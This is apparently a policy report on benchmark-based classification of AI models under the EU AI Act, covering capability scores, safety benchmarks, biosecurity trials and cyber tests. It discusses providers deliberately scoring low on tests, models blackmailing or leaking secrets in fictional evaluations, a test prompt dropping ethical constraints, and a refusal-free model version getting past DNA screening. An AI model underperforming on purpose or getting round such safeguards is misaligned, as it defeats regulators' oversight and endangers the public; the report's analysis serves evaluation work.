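The ranking was tested for stability by removing benchmarks and models. The 33 models form 528 pairs. Dropping one benchmark changed the order of between 18 and 23 pairs, and dropping two changed the order of 53 in the worst case. Randomly removing 20 of the models made very little difference to the ranking. This is good evidence that the broad order does not depend on any one benchmark or on the exact sample of models. It is weaker evidence for the legal use, which depends on which side of the cut-off a model is on. A stable method also does not correct a wrong input, so R1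 would stay near the bottom in most of these variations.

Under the proposal, providers should run the four tests with step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples, and a fixed setting for randomness. They should run MMLU-Pro once and the other tests three times each. The proposal does not specify how many tokens a model may use, the setting that went wrong for R1. A regulator that adopted the method would have to add a token limit high enough for reasoning models and require a rerun whenever a result is below chance.

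### A three-step screen

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money on models that are plainly too weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest testing in stages, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% does not have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
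3. Run the remaining benchmarks, including the two expensive ones, and calculate the overall score.

On the published data, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models. The second step is ambiguous because it removes models that score below "40% and 45% respectively", which could mean below both thresholds or below either. If failing one threshold is enough, the step removes three models and leaves 11. Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, is removed only under this reading. If a model must fail both, only Llama 3.1 70B is removed. Under either reading, nine models reach GPT-4o's score on the four benchmarks, so the screen does not wrongly exclude any model that the full calculation would include.

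Assessing a model in steps makes a bad test more harmful. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at the first step, before anyone saw the absurd result on GPQA-diamond.

### Incentives to score low

A provider that wants to avoid the duties in Article 55 has a reason to do badly. It could train the model to fail particular benchmarks, or run the tests with poor tools and too little effort. The proposal contains several countermeasures:

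- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- The regulator can keep hidden test questions and compare the results with those on the public ones.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the method that the provider says it used, the regulator's result counts.
- A low score is bad publicity, since companies use the same benchmarks to advertise their models.

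Hidden questions and reruns of the provider's method both require the regulator to run tests itself, which is more demanding than collecting scores from providers. Reruns also fail to expose a weak set-up that the provider openly describes, because the regulator would get the same low score by repeating it. Weakening the set-up is hard with multiple-choice questions, where the proposal fixes most of the procedure, but easier with the two benchmarks in which the model works as an agent, where the proposal specifies only a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool.

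Reputation is probably the best deterrent for a company that sells a flagship model. This deterrent weakens as a benchmark ages, because companies stop advertising results on tests that every good model passes, and nobody then notices a poor result.

### Which of the six benchmarks still work

A more basic problem is that old benchmarks become saturated. Once all the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling, normally 100%. The regulator could set the ceiling lower if some of the answer keys are wrong.

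This rule identifies saturation too late. The top three HumanEval scores among the 33 models are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so HumanEval is not saturated under the rule. But the gap between the top two is three exercises out of 164, and the paper described it as plausible by May 2025 that the benchmark no longer meaningfully separated frontier models.

Companies' announcements from late 2025 show how much further the other benchmarks had moved by then. Google reported 91.9% on GPQA-diamond for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 80.9% on the full SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month. Models have improved a good deal since, which leaves the basket in roughly this state:

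| Benchmark | A high score, with its date | Does it still separate leading models in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.0%, February 2025 | No |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2%, February 2025 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 91.9%, November 2025 | Barely; some of the remaining errors may be faulty questions |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.0%, January 2025 | Barely; the authors already thought it might be close to saturation |
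| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 80.9% on all 500 tasks, November 2025 | Hardly; each task is worth two points, so small gaps disappear |
| MLE-bench lite | Not in the worked example | Probably the best of the six, since the projects are long and open-ended |

The four benchmarks in the formula can still identify models far behind the frontier, which is enough to rule out most small models, but they cannot support a threshold just below the best models. A model with perfect results on all four would score 4.90, and one with 90% on MMLU-Pro, 92% on GPQA-diamond and 98% on the other two would already score 4.29. All the differences among today's leading models would have to fit into the narrow range between these scores.

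The paper anticipates this and recommends that the regulator update the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. New benchmarks would have to measure general abilities, be widely accepted and be affordable, meaning about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. Public benchmarks are preferred so that providers can test themselves, although public questions are the most likely to end up in training data.

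Updating the basket every six months is fast for EU law. If the Commission wrote the basket into a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object to each new version, which is half the time until the next one was due. The Commission would need to put only the method in the delegated act and set the list of benchmarks through a quicker procedure, but it is uncertain whether the AI Act allows that.

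### What a moving reference model means for older models

High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so the reference model has to change as better ones appear. Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities when GPT-4o is the reference, but only o1-preview and o3-mini do when o1-preview is the reference. The other seven, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, no longer qualify even though they have not changed.

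Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this consequence. They would place the new cut-off between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. Somebody therefore has to decide which models belong in that group before calculating the cut-off. The method then extends that decision consistently to new models.

A provider would not automatically lose its duties if its model fell below the new cut-off. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the legal presumption still applies, and the guidelines describe no regular review after the notification. If the Commission designated the model, the provider could reasonably cite the higher reference score in a request for reassessment.

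Whether older models should leave the upper tier at all is debatable. An old model can help with a cyberattack just as much after a better model comes out as it could before. It adds little danger if the new model is as easy to get and misuse, because an attacker would use the new one instead. But it can add more if the new model is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the old one. Scores alone don't reflect this difference, so it would be sensible for a regulator to also consider how the provider released a model before letting it leave the upper tier.

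### One score or a profile of abilities

A single score allows strength in one subject to make up for weakness in another. Under the formula, a model can offset a loss of ten points on GPQA-diamond with a gain of about 14 on MATH-level-5. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same score (1.827 and 1.779), but DeepSeek-V3 is nearly ten points better at mathematics and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than five points better at programming. A model could also be outstanding in one dangerous field but stay below the cut-off because it is mediocre elsewhere.

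The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, objects to PCA on more general grounds. PCA only finds abilities on which the models in the table differ. If nearly all or nearly none of them have an ability, it hardly affects the result, however important it is. This matters less in psychology, where the technique has a long history, because the structure of human abilities changes little from one generation to the next, whereas AI models change within months. The team also points out that similar studies of language models have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on which models and benchmarks the researchers used.

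That disagreement does not refute the weaker claim behind the proposal, that one broad factor explains much of the difference between models, since 69 per cent is a large share. But the stability tests removed models at random from a single period, whereas a new generation would change all the top-ranked models at once. The tests therefore do not resolve the objection about changing populations.

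Benchmarks for classifying models should also predict systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*. Hobbhahn and colleagues set aside the question of whether their method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk, and their data includes no test of it.

#### ADeLe's demand levels

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) starts from the questions instead of the models. The team defined 18 abilities in advance, such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of various sciences, and wrote a scale of difficulty for each. A language model uses these scales to rate how much of each ability every question in a large collection requires. Burden and colleagues, who recommend the method for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, report that the collection contains more than 16,000 questions and that human reviewers validated the automatic ratings.

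A made-up example shows how the ratings produce a profile. An evaluator selects all the questions that need logical reasoning at level 3, leaving out any that demand more than level 3 of anything else, so that a failure is unlikely to come from another weakness. A model answers 70% of these questions correctly, and 40% of the equivalent questions at level 4. Its logical reasoning ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time, which here lies between 3 and 4. The evaluator repeats this for every ability, using the same set of answers.

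The profile helps to predict results on new questions. In a test on 15 models, prediction was scored using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For GPT-4o, the score was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks that the predictor had not seen. The ratings also show what a benchmark measures. For MMLU-Pro, only one ability is both claimed by the designers and demanded by the questions, while five others are only claimed or only demanded.

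ADeLe would be a good way for the AI Office to understand a model. It is less clear how the Office would use it to classify one, because the Act requires a yes-or-no answer and a profile contains many numbers. Burden and colleagues consider several ways of averaging the levels, and the choice greatly affects the result. For a model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the ordinary average is 4, the geometric mean (the fourth root of the levels' product) is 3.3, and the harmonic mean, which gives low values even more influence, is 2.5. The ordinary average again lets a strength hide a weakness, while the other two hide an exceptional strength, which is worse when the concern is danger.

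A rule better suited to high-impact capabilities would test whether a model matches the best models on any ability that matters for systemic risk. Someone would still have to choose those abilities, and version 1.0 of ADeLe has no scale for most of the dangerous skills in question. That version dates from early 2025, and its developers say that newer versions are needed for the much stronger models released since then. All four of the Joint Research Centre's experts who recommend ADeLe helped to develop it, so their support is not independent evidence for it.

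#### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in late 2025. Like the PCA score, it reduces a model to one number, but it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and estimates both from the results. In the standard form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

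where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If a is 1 and the model is 2 units above the difficulty, it is 88%.

The main advantage of this method for a regulator is that models do not all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If model A has results on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, they can be compared through benchmark 2. The AI Office could therefore replace HumanEval with a harder benchmark without retesting every old model, some of which may no longer be available. The PCA formula, by contrast, needs a result on every benchmark in the basket, and the 33-model example already had missing results that had to be filled in.

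The ADeLe Team criticise the index for remaining one-dimensional and for having an unstable scale, since its values depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Both criticisms also apply to the PCA score. The unstable scale is manageable if the regulator recalculates the reference model's value together with all the others, because only the comparison between them matters. Recalculation does not overcome the limits of a single dimension. The index would therefore be the more practical choice for finding models near the frontier, with separate tests for dangerous abilities.

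### The Commission's position

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the PCA score, ADeLe's profiles, Epoch's index or any other capability score for classifying models. Doing so would require a delegated act, and this did not appear to be a priority in early 2026. An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report by the news service MLex.

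Even the review had an uncertain outcome. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier. Their providers can use benchmark results to argue for an exemption, but without an official basket of benchmarks, reference model or cut-off, each provider has to choose its own tests and the Commission has to judge each case separately.

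## How far public benchmarks cover the risks the law names

A capability score can show that a model is near the frontier. A provider in the upper tier must also find out whether the model is dangerous, and in what way. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it easier to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
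- **Cyber offence:** it enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it distorts the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the model.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks and examine what could cause them, including a model's propensities. A tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) is therefore a possible source of systemic risk, though not one of the four risks. Companies already run public benchmarks, so these would be the cheapest source of evidence if they test for the relevant risks and their causes.

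### Bench-2-CoP's count

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tried to measure this. They listed 23 benchmarks that five large developers report using, chose five of them and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions:

- MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects (115,700);
- BBQ, questions that probe for social bias (58,492);
- CommonsenseQA (10,962);
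- BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks (6,511);
- Humanity's Last Exam, written by subject experts (2,500);
- TruthfulQA, which tempts models to repeat popular misconceptions (790).

They then took 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the list that figured in the Code's drafting, and asked which of them each question tests. Five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Of the three language models tested against these labels, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them best, with chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled the whole collection. A question could get several labels or none.

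| What the question tests | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
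| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The average gives TruthfulQA the same weight as MMLU, which is much larger. Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to regulation, but their counts give that figure only as a share of all the questions in each benchmark.

Many of the labels fit only loosely. An MMLU question about history counts as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement, although not knowing a date is different from inventing a source. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this. They are less sceptical about Humanity's Last Exam, which they praise as the only benchmark to test seriously whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of its questions, the hallucination label to 1,852 and the unreliability label to 1,855. It is hard to see how three quarters of an academic exam could test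 for harmful behaviour, and the nearly identical counts suggest that Gemini attached the three labels as a set. The sample that the experts checked included only 30 questions from this benchmark.

### What the zeros show

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own to show compliance. That is plainly right for these six benchmarks, and labelling errors could hardly change it. The zeros are much weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because none of the six was built to test a dangerous capability or to run a model as an agent that takes actions. It is therefore unsurprising that MMLU, for example, has no questions about self-replication.

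The selection also removed some of the most relevant material. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety, but repairing real software is closer to cyber offence and automated AI research than anything in CommonsenseQA. They also dropped SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic both report using, when they narrowed their list from 23 to six. They defend the narrow corpus as a picture of the evidence companies publicly offer, and acknowledge that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo run more specialised evaluations.

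Counting questions is also a poor way to measure coverage. Adding a good biosecurity test with 500 questions would raise the CBRN share of the collection from 0.009% to only 0.26%, even if those 500 questions were all a provider needed.

The same problem affects the paper's totals for the four risks. Prandi and colleagues decided which labels contribute to each risk, added up the labels and divided by the number of questions:

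| Risk | Labels | "Coverage" | Largest contributor | Labels closest to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) | 642 for manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use (1,857) | 17 for CBRN capability |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 for offensive cyber capability |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | 31 for autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking |

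The 88.2% figure for manipulation is far too high. It includes all the factual questions that a model might get wrong, all the bias questions, and 9,502 questions labelled as testing several kinds of media, most of which only describe a picture in words. Few of these test whether a model can persuade someone to do or believe something. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the collection, carry the manipulation label. The figure also counts questions with two labels twice, so BBQ adds 59,818 labels to the total although it has only 58,492 questions.

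The three low figures are also too high. Most of the questions counted as covering loss of control are about misalignment, and these are mostly questions from MMLU's philosophy exams that test knowledge of ethical theories.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 (81%) check only for known problems, using fixed prompts, and just two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. About 79% rely on simple pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 72 state which risks they leave out.

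It is hard to judge risk from a pass rate without knowing how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. These make up 0.05% and 5.93% of real queries, so the model would comply with a self-harm request in roughly one of every 90,000 queries and a request for sexual content in roughly one of every 110. Yu and colleagues report a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their formula. The method works for everyday harms but not for CBRN risks, where one successful request could matter more than thousands of refusals.

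### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the three experts behind the capability score, wants to use safety tests earlier, when the Commission decides which models belong in the upper tier. In another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), he argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. He proposes a "dual trigger" based on both high capabilities and harmful propensities that safety benchmarks have demonstrated.

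Thorough safety testing is expensive, so he would do it in two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks, plus efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. A model below the capability threshold that raises no red flags normally needs no further testing.
2. Models above the threshold, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, take demanding tests for specific risks, including CBRN and cyber offence.

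The tiers partly defeat the purpose of the second trigger. A mediocre model that is unusually good at helping with pathogens could fall below the capability threshold and behave well in the simulated chats, so nobody would give it the CBRN test that would have revealed this ability. The first tier also depends on tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two risks Vanschoren considers hardest to test. He calls cybersecurity testing quite mature but says evaluation of these two is in its early stages. One of his examples for manipulation is MakeMePay, which tests whether one AI model can persuade another to hand over money, a very different task from shifting the views of a population.

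He says that safety benchmarks in general cover too little, lack common standards, and sometimes rely on questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. He recommends funding better benchmarks, reviewing them every six months, and adding red-teaming by human experts. He held these views in mid-2025, when he was working from the Code's third draft.

A trigger that covered weak models based only on their propensities would face the same legal objection as one based only on reach. Safety results could more easily support a designation under Annex XIII, alongside other criteria.

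### Whether safety scores add anything to capability scores

A second trigger is useful only if it picks out different models from the first. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models of the time. They ran the models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined the results with PCA, as the Joint Research Centre proposal later did. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

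| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
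| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

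WMDP would probably add little to the dual trigger. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from this abuse, since more capable models get worse safety scores. But its correlation of −0.88 with capability means that a test of hazardous biological knowledge would mostly flag models that a capability test had already flagged. Tests of what a model will do, such as jailbreak tests, correlate much less with capability and so add more information. However, the models in this study ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Among models of similar capability, a WMDP score could still identify one with unusually strong hazardous knowledge.

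Later work found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the same answers are scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was safe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

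The correlation between capability and good behaviour in fictional scenarios varied with the models included. Across 21 models it was −0.44, meaning that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets. Across 40 models it was −0.16, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

The safety benchmarks did not agree with one another either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a weak model can do well by being incompetent. R-Judge has its own flaw. Its headline score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how many of its alarms are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

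F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

When π is 0.527, this score is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, Wang and colleagues do not conclude that they are invalid. But a regulator could not substitute one for another or treat any of them as a general safety score.

### The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index

One attempt to organise such tests around the Code is *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026), which sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks and tested 18 models. The group EuroSafeAI hosts the results as a public index, with scores from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest) and grades from F− to A+.

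Each question goes to the model in three forms:

- **Original:** as published. These results do not count towards the grade, because the model may have seen the question in training.
- **Reworded:** with different wording, a more formal or casual tone, or a different framing, or with a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider.
- **Agentic:** inside an invented workplace, with a role for the model, documents and a reason for the request.

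The "average" score is the mean of the reworded and agentic results. The "worst-case" score takes only the lowest result for each question.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Agentic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
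| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 | 38.9 | 48.0 | 20.5 |

Rewording the questions changed no model's overall score by more than 3.5 points. The agentic versions had a larger effect, with seven models scoring as safer and 11 as less safe. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost more than 20 points. A regulator who saw only results from the original questions would therefore underestimate the differences between models.

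Worst-case scores were 15 to 37 points below the averages. Some of that drop is automatic, since the lowest of several results cannot exceed their average. A model that refuses a dangerous request in four of five phrasings still gets a worst-case score of zero for that question. Comparing models is more informative. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is nearly 15 points lower, so it is more likely to comply if someone keeps rephrasing the request.

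This assumes that the new versions contain the same request. Emmerson and colleagues had a human rater compare 96 of them with the originals, and the rater judged that 83% preserved the harm. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and changes of tone did, although the sample had just eight of each. The agentic versions can also add pressure. In the published example, the model is told to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", an instruction that was not in the original request. A lower score there may be due as much to the instruction as to the realistic setting.

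Models from Anthropic and OpenAI grade the open-ended answers, and these two companies' models also rank first and second in the index. The models' grades matched human raters' grades about as closely as the human raters' grades matched each other, but the comparison covered fewer than 100 answers, too few to rule out favouritism towards a particular company.

The index mainly measures willingness to cause harm. The WMDP results appear on the dashboard but do not affect the grade, and the AgentHarm tasks come without the tools needed to complete them. Users can bring in capability with a slider:

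Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a separate capability score and w is the weight that the user gives to capability. Take a strong model with s = 85 and c = 60, and a weak one with s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0, the strong model leads by 85 to 60. At w = 0.5, it trails by 58 to 69. Nothing in the Act or the Code says which weight is right, and the order of the models depends on it.

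Coverage is still very uneven. Eleven tests count towards the manipulation grade, three towards cyber offence, two towards CBRN and one towards loss of control, yet each risk contributes a quarter of the overall grade. The single loss-of-control test consists of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. It does not test whether a model can evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research. Bench-2-CoP found no questions on these three capabilities a year earlier.

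## Which measurements matter for each systemic risk

Nobody can run every test on every model, so providers have to choose which tests to run, and the AI Office has to choose which results to ask for. A measurement is worth making if it meets three conditions. First, a plausible result would change somebody's decision. Second, the score tracks something that an attacker or the model itself would have to manage before anyone got hurt. Third, different models still get different scores on the test.

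A test that nearly every model passes does not meet the first or third condition. Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that its new model would seriously help a novice make a pathogen, and will build an expensive safeguard if the chance is above 20%. It considers a written test that 99% of dangerous models and 98% of harmless ones would pass. Passing would raise the estimate only to 30.2%. Failing would lower it to 18%, below the company's threshold, but fewer than one model in fifty would fail. Now suppose the company could instead run a laboratory trial that detects real help 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result would raise the estimate to 86% and a negative one would lower it to 12%, so the result would determine whether the company builds the safeguard.

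Among the Code's four named risks, cyberattack has the tests that come closest to meeting all three conditions. Manipulation has the poorest.

### Weapons

The published tests for this risk mostly concern biology. The most useful written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover troubleshooting virology experiments, which people usually learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next flagship.

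Epoch AI found that models had come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where scores still have room to rise. But the VCT has lost much of its value for policy. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that when models scored below experts, companies could cite the gap to help rule out a serious risk. A score above every expert can't help rule out that risk, and it doesn't show how much the model would help a person.

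Tests in which the model works as an agent come closer to the steps of an attack. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model compared beat the median expert on three computer tasks: designing DNA fragments that assemble into a viral sequence, getting fragments past the screening software that DNA suppliers use, and programming a laboratory robot. Refusals make such scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then solved part of it anyway, while Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a related test on human pathogens, so its raw score there is a poor measure of its knowledge. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. That version usually found a way past one commercial screening system, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for release refused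 the task.

#### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, directly measured what novices could do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the study, which randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

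Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received no protocol and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent protein.

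Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) managed all three, against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did better in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

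On-screen tests give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which compares the two studies, puts the on-screen gain at 4.16-fold. That ratio measures accuracy, while the other study's ratio measures completed laboratory work, so a regulator should not read one as a forecast of the other.

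Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. First, experts write the questions in tests such as the VCT in technical language, and they can spot bad answers that novices often miss. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents, so people with models ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. 40% never uploaded an image, although a model could help interpret a photograph of sick cells. However, heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

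The result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had tried to predict it, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Far fewer participants finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% of participants finishing to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. For the imaginary company above, a negative result from a trial with 36% power would lower the chance of serious help only from 30% to 22%, so the company would still build its safeguard.

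The trial also measured models from mid-2025, and four new ones came out while it was running. In METR's post, one of the people who ran the trial proposes a new round about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still informative. Finding people who can run such trials is harder than funding them. The trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. Waiting six months for a result is acceptable only if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do for a model whose weights are public.

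#### Experts and the remaining steps

Trained biologists may be better people to study than novices, because they can ask better questions, catch mistakes, and have less left to learn before becoming dangerous. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks, although the experts still had to supply the judgement. Anthropic ran trials for Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists planned virology work on paper. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is the older of the two Opus models but did better, which suggests that a difference of one failure may be noise. Nobody appears to have published a trial with experts in a laboratory.

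Companies therefore have to make judgements that could go either way, based on limited evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treats Mythos 5 as able to help make known biological or chemical weapons but not new ones, and acknowledges that the judgement about new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models.

A laboratory trial could at least give a number that people have agreed in advance to act on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold effect in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The evidence is still weakest on whether people can carry out in a laboratory what a model correctly tells them. Even the trial left out buying the materials, setting up a laboratory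 and combining the separate tasks into one project.

### Cyberattack

In cybersecurity, a computer can carry out the attack itself, so a test can include most of the steps a real attacker would take. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag contests, which set one puzzle at a time, such as finding the flaw in a program. Solving the puzzle reveals a hidden string, so scoring is easy. Before April 2025, no model could solve the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

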